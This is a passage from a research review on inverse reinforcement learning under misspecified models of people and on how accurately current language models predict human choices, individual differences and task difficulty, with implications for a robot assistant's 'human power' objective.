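In Hong and colleagues' tests, small errors in the human model led only to small errors in the inferred reward. The first tests used three small grids, in which a simulated person could head for a distant goal of unknown value or settle for a nearer reward of 1. Lava lay in between, and moves went astray 30 percent of the time. The person either underestimated this risk or cared too little about the future. In the Lunar Lander game, the robot had to infer the landing pad's location from the behaviour of a pilot who misjudged the engines or was still learning to fly.

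For the test with human data, the researchers recorded ten people and trained a program to imitate them. These players tended not to allow for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers then gave the robot a series of human models, ranging from a near-optimal pilot to the imitation. The robot inferred the location more accurately as the model got closer to the imitation.

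The tests were easy in that the robot had to infer only one number each time, which gave it little opportunity to confuse very different motives. In the last test, the best model available to the robot was the same program that stood in for the players, so at that end of the series the model was correct by construction.

The theory is less reassuring than the tests. Hong and colleagues prove that the divergence grows at most in proportion to the error in the person's discount factor. For one of their grids, with five actions, rewards up to 3 and an assumed discount factor of 0.98, the formula allows a divergence of 500 if the person's true factor is 0.97. By comparison, a prediction that gives a 1 percent probability to something the person always does has a divergence of only 4.6.

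### A wrong discount rate

Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate, of the University of Oxford, are much more pessimistic. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023), they ask which errors in a model of behaviour are tolerable if the robot has unlimited data. They consider three models. The first assumes that people always choose the best action, and the second is the Boltzmann rule. The third, maximum causal entropy, assumes that people weigh reward against keeping their choices varied, now and later. Such a person might take a direct train instead of a slightly faster route with tight connections, because a single mistake would ruin the faster one.

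| Model of the person | Errors it tolerates if the robot needs only the best plans | Errors it tolerates if the robot must rank all plans |
|---|---|---|
| Always chooses the best action | None | Can't rank them all even if the model is correct |
| Boltzmann rule | Any that leave the best actions the likeliest in every situation and all others possible | A wrong beta |
| Maximum causal entropy | No simple description | A wrong weight on variety |

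A wrong beta does no harm here because behaviour under the Boltzmann rule depends only on beta multiplied by the values. If someone takes the garden key 88 percent of the time, a robot that sets beta to 2 infers a difference in value of 1, and a robot that sets it to 4 infers a difference of 0.5. Both conclude that the person prefers the garden. The earlier advice to guess low when setting beta still matters when the robot has seen only a few choices and picks from a fixed list of rewards, which it can't rescale.

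None of the three models is robust to an error in the discount factor. Suppose someone can go from the hall to the garden directly, which is worth 0.5, or through the kitchen. The robot assumes a discount factor of 0.95 and considers two possible rewards. Under the first, entering the kitchen is worth 1 and leaving it is worth 0. Under the second, entering is worth 96 and leaving is worth −100. At 0.95, the detour is worth 96 − 0.95 × 100 = 1 under the second reward, the same as under the first, so both rewards imply the same behaviour and the robot can't tell them apart. At 0.96, the detour is still worth 1 under the first reward but 0 under the second, which makes the direct route better. With a large enough gain and loss, any error in the discount factor, however small, would have this effect.

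Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, show that the resulting error can be large. They use a distance that is 0 if two rewards rank all plans in the same order, 1 if the orders are opposite, and about 0.5 if the rewards are unrelated. They can't guarantee a distance below 0.5 if the discount factor is even slightly wrong, or if the robot is wrong about how the world responds to actions. In one example, two rewards rank plans in the same order on a slippery floor, where steps sometimes go diagonally, but in opposite orders on a firm one.

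These are worst cases, and a single odd pair of rewards is enough to rule out a guarantee. For example, hardly anyone gains a reward of 96 by entering a kitchen and loses 100 by leaving it. Skalse and Abate accept that a shorter list of possible rewards could exclude such pairs, as long as it includes the true reward. Heitzig and Potham's goals may avoid this particular problem, because a person either reaches them or doesn't, so they can't include rewards that offset each other.

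### Why the two groups disagree

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a large error. Suppose someone values the garden 0.01 more than the workshop, and a robot infers the reverse. At beta 2, the person takes the garden key on 50.5 percent of mornings, while the values the robot inferred predict 49.5 percent, so a tiny flaw in the model could cause the mistake. By Hong and colleagues' measure, the squared error would be 0.0004, which is almost perfect. By Skalse and Abate's, the distance would be 1, the worst possible, because the robot has the person's preferences backwards. If the robot instead doubled every value, the squared error could be large, but the distance would be 0.

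Skalse and Abate prove that under any continuous model, including the Boltzmann rule, an arbitrarily small change in behaviour can almost completely reverse the ranking. But in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), they note that their proof relies on people who hardly care about the outcome, and that such people are probably rare. These people also lose little from a reversal, at most 0.01 per morning in the example, so the squared error seems the better guide there. The distance would matter more if the robot treated everyone's preferences as equally strong.

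Hong and colleagues assume that a single reward fits the data best, which excludes the kitchen pair. Skalse and Abate object that this is false in most real cases, and they call the log-concavity condition "rather opaque". That condition fails in an example from Hong and colleagues, where going up is the best move from the centre of a small grid if a certain reward is low or high, but not if it is in between. Hong and colleagues' positive theorem concerns an average over the data and the situations people are usually in, while Skalse and Abate want a guarantee for every possible reward.

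The two groups agree that a reward learned in one environment can mislead a robot in another. Skalse and Abate find that if the Boltzmann or maximum-entropy model is correct, the remaining ambiguity is harmless as long as the robot stays in the environment where it learned, but they can't guarantee good results once the environment changes. This is a serious limitation for an assistant meant to increase what people can do, because the assistant changes their environment whenever it succeeds.

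Observing people in several environments may help show what they want. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a 2022 proof that if the environments differ enough, the learned reward will transfer to new ones even though it is not fully identified. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that, with enough data, the learned reward does about as well in a new environment as the person's own behaviour would, even if the person is slightly mistaken about their objective or more random than the robot assumes. This result requires that a single reward close to their true one explain what the person does in every environment, so it wouldn't cover someone whose mistakes vary with the environment.

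Recent work confirms the older limits for data from a single environment. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states that if two rewards produce the same behaviour, no method that uses only that behaviour can tell them apart. According to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025), if the assumed model of decisions is wrong, the calculation still yields a well-defined reward, but it may not be the person's own. An auditor therefore can't treat a well-defined reward as evidence that the model was right.

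### Unable or unwilling

A person who never takes the stairs may be unable to climb them or may prefer the lift. If the lift has never broken down, records of their movements will look the same in both cases. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of methods for inferring why people choose their routes and activities, warns that a learned reward can absorb constraints missing from the data. A system with no information about someone's bad knees could therefore infer that they dislike stairs. It would then have no reason to help them get upstairs. The opposite mistake is to treat everything a person doesn't do as something they can't do, which leads to help they don't need.

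This problem still applies to Heitzig and Potham's robot, even though the robot ignores what people actually want, because it needs a goal-conditioned human policy, which is what Armstrong and Mindermann call a planner. A robot that infers goals can tolerate some mistakes about the planner if it gets the reward right, but one that computes human power relies on the planner alone. For example, a wrong beta is harmless in Skalse and Abate's analysis, but it led to the overlong menus described earlier.

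The three accounts of the person who takes the garden key every morning therefore differ in ability as well as preference. The table uses the keys example, with zeta set to 2 and the two rooms as the only goals. The person who chooses badly is now someone who has mixed up the keys.

| Account of the person | Chance of reaching the garden if they want it | Chance of reaching the workshop if they want it | Human power without help |
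|---|---|---|---|
| Wants the garden and knows the keys | 1 | 1 | 1 bit |
| Takes the garden key whatever they want | 1 | 0 | 0 bits |
| Wants the workshop but has mixed up the keys | 0 | 0 | Neither room within reach |

If the robot fetches the keys and opens both doors, the person has 0.85 bits. The robot should therefore leave the first person alone and help the other two, although all three behaved the same way.

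Less extreme cases are just as ambiguous. Suppose someone ends up in the garden on about 80 percent of mornings. They may want the garden 80 percent of the time and never take the wrong key, which gives them 1 bit. They may want it 90 percent of the time and take the right key 88 percent of the time, which gives them 0.63 bits. Or they may always want it and take the right key 80 percent of the time, which gives them 0.36 bits. Observing a thousand more mornings would make the estimate of 80 percent more precise, but it wouldn't favour any of these explanations.

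Even this range depends on assuming that the person picks the right key at least half the time and that they are equally reliable whichever room they want. Without the second assumption, their chance of reaching the workshop when they want to could be anything from 0 to 1. Records from other people would narrow this down only if the auditor assumed that this person was about as able as those people, which is doubtful for anyone with an unusual disability.

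*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) suggests a more careful way to use such records. For AI agents, it identifies which actions are possible under any of the explanations that fit their behaviour, rather than choosing one explanation. An auditor could likewise report human power as a range, which in the 80 percent case would run from 0.36 bits to 1 bit. The 0.85 bits that the robot can provide by fetching the keys falls inside that range, so the records don't show whether it should help. To find out, the auditor would have to ask the person each morning which room they wanted, or run an experiment that assigns them a room.

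## How well current models predict what people will choose

Armstrong and Mindermann's argument assumes an AI that can predict a person perfectly, and current models are far from that. Some predict people's average behaviour well enough to be useful, but they are much worse at predicting how individuals differ.

### Learning from millions of choices

In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) present Centaur, a language model that predicts what people do in psychology experiments. They gathered data from 160 experiments in which about 60,000 people made more than 10 million choices, such as which of several options with unknown payoffs to try next. They wrote out every trial as text and trained Llama 3.1 70B, an open model that Meta released in 2024, to fill in the human responses. Training left the original parameters unchanged and adjusted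 only a small set of new ones, equal to 0.15 percent of the model's size.

The researchers held back one participant in ten for testing. They also tried Centaur on experiments that differed from those in its training data. The table shows how much probability each model typically gave to the choice a person actually made. (It converts the published scores, which are average logarithms, so these are geometric means.)

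| Test | Centaur | Llama without the extra training | Specialised psychological models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people in familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| A familiar task about spaceships, retold with magic carpets | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| A familiar kind of task with three options instead of two | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logical reasoning, a new subject | 19% | 15% | None available |

When predicting the choices of new people, Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment. People's choices are partly random, so even the best possible model would stay well below 100 percent. The rise from 57 to 64 percent is therefore a larger share of the possible improvement than it may seem.

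In these tests, Centaur saw each person's real earlier choices before predicting the next one. An assistant planning a whole morning has to build each prediction on its own earlier predictions, so errors can compound. Binz and colleagues ran this harder test on three kinds of experiment. In one, where people had to balance trying an unfamiliar option against sticking with a good one, simulated participants scored 54.1 on average and real ones 52.8. In another, the simulations reproduced the mix of learning strategies found among real participants. In the third, Centaur, like real participants, was much better at guessing other people's moves than a computer program's. These results are better than the best Minecraft imitator's, but the tasks are much simpler than building a house.

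Psychological theory still helps, especially when data are scarce. Plonsky, Apel and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning*, describe a competition to predict how often people would pick each of two gambles. Teams could train their models on 210 problems and had to predict 60 new ones. The winning team fed a machine-learning program the predictions of a psychological model called BEAST, along with the separate tendencies that BEAST combines. As *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making* explains, a simulated person in BEAST picks gamble A over gamble B if

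(estimated average payoff of A − estimated average payoff of B) + (average of a few imagined outcomes of A − average of a few imagined outcomes of B) + noise > 0

*Predicting Human Choice Between Textually Described Lotteries* (2025) reports that the partial bias in the imagined outcomes is enough to reproduce 14 well-documented oddities in how people choose.

Plonsky and colleagues scored each model by how many people an experimenter would have to observe before their average choice predicted the next person's choice better than the model did. The winner scored 23.7. A model based on BEAST with no machine learning came second with 22.7, which was not significantly worse. The only entry that used no psychological theory scored 15.2 and came sixteenth out of 20. On gambles where people got no feedback, BEAST alone was typically off by 10 percentage points in predicting the share of people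 who chose each option. The best version of prospect theory, an account of how people weigh gains, losses and probabilities, was off by 14.

These results are old, but later work supports them. Plonsky and colleagues report that a model of this hybrid type outperforms deep learning on large datasets, and the journal article, *Predicting human decisions with behavioural theories and machine learning* (2025), argues that theory improves predictions even when data are plentiful. Theory would probably help an assistant new to a household even more, because it would have very little data about the people there.

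### What Centaur's critics dispute

The critics mostly accept that Centaur predicts behaviour well but object to calling it a model of the mind. Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) argue in *Not Even Wrong* that it contains no account of the mechanisms that produce behaviour. A serious theory of memory rules some things out, such as memories that become easier to recall as time passes. They argue that Centaur could learn to predict data like that as readily as real data. They ran no experiment of their own, but they point out that Centaur reads a written version of each experiment, while the original participants may have looked at pictures or worked against the clock. Binz and colleagues had not tested whether people given the written version behave in the same way.

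In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) tested other language models on the task behind the spaceship story, in which people learn from rewards over two linked choices. They gave the models information about the task's structure but did not train them on it. Some of these models fitted people's behaviour about as well as Centaur did. Da Pelo and colleagues conclude that a good fit is no evidence of human-like thinking. Their result also suggests that a capable model may not need Centaur's training to predict people well, though they tested this on only one task.

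In *Zenon's Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models*, Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2026) go further and argue that Centaur's 160 experiments are a single task, because in each one the model reads the beginning of a text and continues it. They think this is compatible with celebrating how well it does so. In *Not Even Wrong*, Orr and colleagues note that Binz and colleagues had already moderated their position. An early draft called Centaur the first true unified model of human cognition, but the published article makes no claim that strong.

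An assistant doesn't need a theory of the mind as long as its predictions are right, but those predictions can fail when the assistant changes the situation. Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, points out that dislike of risk, dislike of losses, and attention can all explain the same risky choices. These explanations may predict the same choices throughout the training data but different ones once a robot starts unlocking doors and adding options to menus. Centaur's success with altered experiments is some reassurance, but replacing spaceships with magic carpets in an experiment's story is a much smaller change than adding a robot to a household.

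### Expecting too much rationality

General-purpose language models tend to overestimate how rational people are. *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) tested how five models from 2024 predicted people's choices in 9,831 problems. Each problem offered two gambles, such as a guaranteed $5 or a 50% chance of $10, and at least 15 people had answered it. The researchers compared the predictions with these answers and with a simple standard of rationality, choosing the gamble with the higher expected value (the average payoff over many plays).

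When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions of people's choices correlated at 0.94 with the expected-value rule, while people's actual choices correlated with the rule at only 0.48. GPT-4o's predictions correlated at 0.61 with the actual choices. The smallest model, Llama 3 8B, predicted less rational choices, which correlated at 0.57 with the rule.

Reasoning raised the correlation between predictions and people's choices for all four models that Liu and colleagues tested with and without it. But it also increased the average squared error for three of the four, from 0.11 to 0.16 for Llama 3 70B. In a sample of problems, models that reasoned gave the same answer every time, which amounts to predicting that everyone will choose the same gamble, although real people split between the gambles.

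A robot that used such predictions would in effect set beta close to infinity, so in the keys example it would never help, even if the person often took the wrong key.

Liu and colleagues also asked GPT-4o what monkeys would choose. Its predictions were less rational, and closer to what people had chosen.

The expected-value rule is a narrow standard, though, because it treats risk aversion as a mistake. Someone who takes a certain $5 over a 50% chance of $12 may just prefer less risk. The study therefore shows that the models mispredict people's choices, but not how much of the gap comes from human error. The distinction matters for human power because mistakes reduce a person's ability to reach their goals, while a preference for less risk doesn't.

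People make a similar error about each other, generally assuming that others choose what they like best. In an earlier experiment, participants saw which of several sets of objects another person had picked and judged what that person preferred. Their judgements fitted this assumption, and GPT-4o's judgements of the same 47 cases correlated with theirs at 0.97.

Human raters are therefore unlikely to notice the bias. If they judge whether a model's account of someone's behaviour is plausible, they will probably approve it because they share the assumption behind it. Auditors should instead compare the model's predictions with recorded choices.

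More recent studies suggest that the tendency persists, although they mostly test what models choose for themselves. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that models that reason before answering maximise expected gains unless instructed otherwise. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared five models from 2024 and early 2025 with 360 people on three decision tasks, and most of the models came close to the best possible play. In one task, players bet on whether a coin was in a red or a blue box and could see how many boxes of each colour there were. People bet about a quarter of their points when the split was 6 to 4, and much more when it was 9 to 1. Two of the models, o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1, bet about 90 percent whatever the split.

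If a developer simulates people by asking a model to act as a person, these habits become errors in the simulation. Liu and colleagues found similar results whether they asked a model to predict a person's choice or to make the choice itself.

### Expecting too much strategy

A human model also has to predict what people expect of each other, and here too language models often overestimate how far people reason. Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025), in *Strategizing with AI*, tested this with a game in which each player picks a number from 0 to 100 and whoever is closest to half the average wins. Someone who expects the others to average 50 will pick 25. Someone who expects the others to pick 25 will pick 12 or 13, and if everyone continues this reasoning indefinitely, they all pick 0.

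The researchers, from HSE University in Russia and the University of Lausanne, recreated 16 versions of the game from earlier experiments with people. They had five models from 2024 and 2025 play each version 50 times, telling each model that it had the same skills and education as the other players. In the best-known version, students had picked 27 on average. The models' averages were all lower, ranging from 2 for Llama 4 Maverick to 20 for GPT-4o, so telling them they were similar to the other players did not make them choose as the students had.

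Alekseenko and colleagues report exceptions to this pattern in the *Journal of Economic Behavior and Organization*. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini guessed slightly too high against people at game theory conferences, who had averaged 19. In a two-player version, where people averaged 22, rewording the instructions raised GPT-4o mini's average from 20 to 30. Small models also guessed high. In the best-known version, a Llama model with 1 billion parameters averaged 49, while one with 405 billion averaged 21. The researchers also cite another game in which language models are less sophisticated than people.

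The models were better at judging differences between groups. All five guessed lower against opponents who had scored well on a test of careful thinking than against those who had scored badly, which matches how the two groups play. An assistant might therefore judge correctly which of two households needs more help coordinating, but still give both too little.

### Predicting one person rather than people in general

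An assistant in a home has to predict particular people. One approach is a digital twin, a language model given one real person's data and asked to answer as that person would. Joon Sung Park and colleagues reported a promising early result with twins of about 1,000 people, each built from a two-hour interview. The twins matched people's answers to a large social survey 85 percent as accurately as the people matched their own answers when they retook it two weeks later.

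A larger test was much less encouraging. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, built twins from people's answers to more than 500 questions about their personality, thinking skills, economic preferences and background. They ran 19 new studies with 1,784 of the same people and compared each person with their twin on 164 outcomes, such as whether they would share an article or apply for a job. The studies were new, so the language model could not have seen their results in training.

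| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with the person's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random answers, no language model) | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Everything, including the 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Accuracy is 1 minus the average gap between the twin's answer and the person's, as a share of the scale. Random answers score 0.629, so 0.748 is less impressive than it looks. Giving the twins all the data on a person, rather than only demographic facts, improved accuracy by just 0.002, which is not statistically significant. The correlation measures how well the twins capture differences between people, such as whether they give higher answers for people who answered higher. The additional data improved the correlation more, but at 0.197 it is still low.

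The two studies conflict less than they seem. Park and colleagues calculated their correlation across questions for each person, so a twin can score well just by giving the typical answer to each question. Peng and colleagues calculated theirs across people for each question, so giving the typical answer doesn't help. They also note that the data behind the earlier study are not public, which makes it hard to tell how much the interviews revealed about people's answers.

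Peng and colleagues describe five distortions in their twins. The twins are too similar to one another, rely on stereotypes, represent some groups better than others, have ideological biases, and are too rational, which is the bias Liu and colleagues found.

Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, explain why a twin can look accurate while capturing little about its person. If people rate an offer of help at 60 out of 100 on average, a twin that predicts 60 for everybody will often be close. If one person rates it at 80, personal data should help the twin predict the extra 20 points, which Ahn and colleagues call the person's deviation.

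In four public datasets, the language models' predictions explained between 1.8 and 10.8 percent of the variation in these deviations. In all four, the models did worse overall than predicting the other participants' average answer. This is a demanding comparison, because an assistant facing a new situation won't have other people's answers to look up. The comparison still shows that high accuracy isn't evidence of knowledge about the individual.

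Some of the variation is impossible to predict because people are inconsistent. To find out how much, Ahn and colleagues used a survey in which about 2,000 people answered the same questions twice, typically four weeks apart. They estimated that 39 percent of the variation in deviations was noise and 61 percent was stable. Most of the stable part came from how particular people respond to particular questions, as when someone usually welcomes help but hates being helped with keys. The twins captured about a tenth of this part, while a person's own earlier answer to the same question captured 58 percent.

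Richer descriptions and different models made little difference. In the data from Peng and colleagues, GPT-4.1's predictions explained 2.2 percent of the variation when it was given demographic facts and 4.4 percent when it was given the full record. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did no better. Ridge regression, a standard statistical method, explained 9 percent using the same records, so the records contained useful information that the language models did not use. But the regression had the advantage of learning from other people's answers to the same questions.

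In one dataset, further training on people's answers widened the spread of the twins' answers from 63 percent of the human spread to 93 percent. But in both datasets where Ahn and colleagues could check, the training made the twins capture less of how particular people respond to particular questions. An auditor who looked only at whether the twins vary as much as real people would have counted the training as an improvement.

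The twins did much better on questions about which policies people supported, perhaps because people's background and general outlook reveal a lot about their political views. Background and outlook probably reveal much less about whether someone can tell two keys apart, and watching the person try the keys a few times is likely to be more informative than a two-hour interview about their life.

### Simulated users in product tests

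Developers also use language models to stand in for customers and patients when testing a product. *Probe What-If Worlds Before You Ship* (Zhu, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes 12 such studies for industry partners, some of which compared GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash as the simulated users. These models are much newer than those in the studies above. Zhu and colleagues didn't check the results against real users, and present the findings as ideas to test on people.

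In one of their studies, simulated drivers asked a car assistant to cancel a stop on a route. Some volunteered their preferences, while others, otherwise identical, mentioned them only when asked. Those who volunteered got what they wanted 18 to 44 percentage points more often. If real drivers are less forthcoming than simulated ones, a test like this could greatly overstate how well the assistant works. The simulated user described earlier was too forthcoming in this way, giving away its hidden goals in response to vague questions.

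The three models usually agreed on the main conclusions. This agreement makes it less likely that a result is a quirk of one model, but it is only weak evidence that the result is true of people, because different models can share a bias. For example, all the models that Liu and colleagues tested with reasoning predicted that people would choose more rationally than they do.

The descriptions given to the simulated users also mattered a great deal. In a study of a business contract, simulated clients with a personal description preferred one revision to another by 17 percentage points. Without the descriptions, the preference reversed, to 16 points the other way. (The instructions differed in other respects too, so the descriptions may not be the whole cause.)

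The reasons simulated users give for their choices can be convincing without being realistic. *Reason-Mediated Behavioral Models for Auditing LLM Social Simulators* (2026) used people's own reasons to predict whether they would buy a product, then replaced those with simulated reasons. The real reasons gave the best predictions, and the simulated ones often made the predictions worse.

### Which errors would change the human power score

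Inconsistency in people's choices does not distort the human power score if the model predicts how often it occurs, but the score is too high if the model leaves it out. Suppose someone takes the right key on 88 percent of mornings. The best single guess is that they will take the right key, but a robot that treats this guess as certain gives the person 1 bit of human power instead of 0.63. Language models that reason and then give a single answer make this kind of error, and a test that counts only correct guesses would not penalize them for it.

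Models systematically make people too similar, which makes the score too low for some people and too high for others. Suppose one person reaches the right room 98 percent of the time and another 70 percent, and a human model shrinks the difference between them to 63 percent of its true size, as the twins did with survey answers. The model would then predict success rates of 93 and 75 percent. With zeta at 2, it would underrate the first person by 0.16 bits and overrate the second by 0.21. The robot would fetch the keys for the first person, who would have done better alone. The error about the second person would do more damage in an objective that combines several people, because the least powerful person has the greatest weight.

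Errors about people's opinions would matter less, because the human power score for a single choice ignores what people want. A twin that got someone's politics wrong could still give the right answer. Such errors would affect the score where it depends on what people will do, as when the robot estimates how likely someone is to press its pause button.

Sensitivity to wording is a different kind of error because it comes from the model. GPT-4o mini's average guess rose from 20 to 30 when the phrasing changed, though the human players were the same. A robot using such a model of people could give the same person two different scores when only the wording differed. Auditors can check for this without new data from people by asking for the same prediction in several ways and seeing whether the robot's decision stays the same.

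## How well current models predict what people can do and how well they live

There is much less evidence on ability than on choice, because most records of behaviour don't show what people were trying to do. Exams are the main exception, because nearly everyone who sits one wants to answer correctly. The share who get a question right is therefore a fair measure of how many can. Often hundreds or thousands of people have answered the same question, so exams provide the best measurements of ability, though they test a narrow range of abilities.

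### Difficulty and ability on one scale

The share of people who get a question wrong is a simple measure of its difficulty, but it depends on who took the exam. Item response theory, the standard statistical approach in testing, separates the two. It gives each person an ability, theta, and each question (or "item") a difficulty, b, on the same scale. In its simplest form, the Rasch model,

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(theta − b)))

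Someone whose ability equals the question's difficulty has an even chance of answering correctly. If their ability is 2 higher, the chance is 0.88. Someone with a beta of 2 has the same chance of picking the right key from two, because the two formulas have the same form. Fuller versions add one parameter for lucky guesses and another for how sharply a question separates stronger people from weaker ones.

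Exam boards estimate a question's difficulty, b, from real answers, so they don't know how hard a new question is until enough people have answered it. Researchers have therefore tested whether language models can predict b.

A model that underestimates how hard a task is will overestimate how often people succeed at it. Suppose it predicts that someone will reach a goal 85 percent of the time, but they succeed only 60 percent of the time. With zeta at 2, the goal's contribution to human power is too high by 2 × log2(0.85 / 0.60), or 1.0 bits. A robot that relied on this prediction and had a 75 percent chance of success itself would wrongly leave the task to the person. If this is the only goal that counts, the person would lose 0.64 bits of power.

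### Which questions people find hard

*Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) asked 21 language models to rate the difficulty of exam questions, given the correct answers, and compared their ratings with difficulties measured on real students. The table gives rank correlations, which are 1 if a model puts the questions in the same order as the students' results and 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

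| Exam | Questions | Average correlation, 21 models | GPT-5 | Share of the hardest third that over 90% of models solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US medical licensing (USMLE) | 667 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 70% |
| Cambridge English reading | 793 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 22% |
| SAT reading and writing | 1,338 | 0.29 | 0.38 | 26% |
| SAT mathematics | 1,385 | 0.41 | 0.25 | 32% |

The smallest and oldest models did worst, with Llama 2 7B averaging 0.04. Greater capability helped only up to a point, as GPT-4.1 averaged 0.44 and the newer GPT-5 only 0.34. The models' ratings clustered towards the easy end. They also matched one another more closely than they matched the students' results, especially among the stronger models. Averaging the ratings of the best models raised the correlation for SAT mathematics from 0.56 to 0.66, but did not raise it for the medical questions.

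Li and colleagues attribute this to a "curse of knowledge", in which a model that solves nearly every question gets little information from its own attempts about which ones people find hard. Its difficulty ratings also barely reflect its own failures. Given one question that a model got wrong and one that it got right, the model rated the first as harder only 56 percent of the time on average, when guessing would give 50 percent.

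More recent results are somewhat better. In *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction*, Xiong, Walker and Jiang (2026) had Claude Opus 5 rate the difficulty of exam questions. Its ratings correlated with real difficulty at 0.44 on 201 of the same USMLE questions and at 0.49 on 158 questions from a licensing exam for physician assistants. The best system in a 2024 competition had reached 0.25 on the USMLE questions. A combination of smaller models that an exam board could run on its own computers did as well as Claude Opus 5 after the researchers fitted it to questions of known difficulty.

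The most useful signal in that combination came from showing a model two questions and asking which was harder. The best of the smaller models, Gemma 4 31B, chose correctly about 64 percent of the time, and over 80 percent of the time when the questions differed most in actual difficulty. Ten to fifteen comparisons per question gave about 95 percent of the benefit of forty.

Comparisons of this kind only rank tasks by difficulty, though, and a robot needs a success rate. The decision to fetch the keys depends on whether the person's chance of success is above or below 95 percent, which can't be worked out from the fact that keys are harder for them than light switches.

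Brant, Kühn and Pang (2026), in *Estimating Exam Item Difficulty with LLMs*, tested how accurately models estimate the difficulty of exam questions, as well as how accurately they rank them. They took 1,031 questions from ENEM, Brazil's national high school exam, and converted the official difficulties to a scale from 1 to 10. Ten models from 2024 and 2025 rated the questions on that scale, and all ten underestimated difficulty. On average, OpenAI's o3 was too low by about 3 points, GPT-4o by about 1.8 and most of the others by about 1. Underestimates made up 92 percent of the largest errors.

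The most accurate model at rating question difficulty, a small version of Llama 3, had a typical error of 1.40 points with its best instructions. Giving every question the average difficulty would have produced a smaller error, 1.19. The model did relatively well only because its ratings stayed near the middle, and they correlated at just 0.10 with the real order of difficulty. The best correlation among the models was 0.37.

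One point on the scale equals two thirds of a unit of b. If we use the Rasch model for simplicity, underestimating a task's difficulty by one point turns a true success rate of 88 percent into a predicted 94 percent, and a true rate of 27 percent into a predicted 42 percent. With zeta at 2, the first error inflates human power by 0.17 bits and the second by 1.27 bits, so the same mistake about a task has a much larger effect for someone who usually fails at it.

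The Brazilian result is weaker evidence of overestimation than it looks, because a rating of 4 out of 10 does not correspond to a particular percentage of students succeeding. Some of the gap may come from how models use a ten-point scale. Brant and colleagues also gave the models a different version of the exam, translated into English and with descriptions in place of pictures. In mathematics, students found questions with pictures easier than those without, while the models rated the two kinds about the same.

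A constant correction removed much of the error. For o3, it cut the typical error across all the instructions tried from 3.5 points to 1.8. But the researchers needed real students' results to find the constant, and they warn that it must be rechecked for each new group. Telling a model which country the students came from was no substitute, because it moved the ratings by only about a third of a point and the changes didn't consistently follow real differences in performance.

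### Imitating people who know less

If a model's own ability keeps it from judging what is hard, a developer might prompt it to answer as a weaker student would. Li and colleagues tried this with short instructions to act as a student of low, average or high proficiency, and the models' accuracy typically changed by less than one percentage point. GPT-5 answered 94.6 percent of the medical questions correctly with no assigned role and 93.9 percent as a weak student. Averaging its difficulty ratings across the roles raised their correlation with real difficulty from 0.34 to 0.47, but the researchers attribute this to noise cancelling out.

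More specific instructions work better. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used a 15-question test on subtracting fractions that 536 middle-school students had taken. The researchers ran six models, two of them both with and without step-by-step reasoning, and had each version simulate 536 students in three ways. In the first, they asked for a typical student's answers. In the other two, they told the model which of five skills, such as borrowing from a whole number, a particular student had mastered. They assigned each skill by coin flip in the second, and in the third they made each combination of skills as common as it was among the real students. The table shows how far the average simulated pass rate was above or below the real one, in percentage points.

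| Model | Typical student | Random skills | Skills matched to the real students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, reasoning | +23 | −19 | +2 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash, reasoning | +44 | −16 | +5 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash, no reasoning | +27 | −8 | +4 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning | +45 | +7 | +20 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, no reasoning | +16 | −20 | −2 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | +3 | −15 | −7 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | −10 | −22 | −13 |
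| Mistral Small 3.2 | −20 | −31 | −28 |

These errors are measured against actual success rates, so they are better evidence than ratings out of ten of whether models overestimate or underestimate students. When asked about a typical student, the three versions that reasoned overestimated the success rate by 23 to 45 points, while two of the weaker models underestimated it.

Part of the overestimate comes from asking the model to answer as a typical student. If 60 percent of students get a question right, the typical student gets it right, so a model that always answers as that student will predict a pass rate of 100 percent. In 536 attempts to answer as the typical student, Gemini 3.1 Pro produced only five different patterns of right and wrong answers, while the real students produced 267. When the simulated students were assigned random skills, it produced 133.

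Assigning skills to simulated students by coin flip made nearly every model underestimate real students. The researchers estimated that a third of the real students had mastered all five skills, but coin flips give all five to only one simulated student in 32. So the same model can overestimate or underestimate people, depending on the assumptions about them in its instructions.

The last column shows the best case, because Zhou and colleagues took the combinations of skills from the same students whose results they were predicting. In that case, Gemini 3.1 Pro's typical error on a question was only 9 percentage points. The test is also short, and because it is old and public, the models may have seen it in training. A model can have a small average error and still be far off on single questions. Qwen 3.5 122B was only 3 points too high for the typical student, but its typical error on a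 single question was 37 points.

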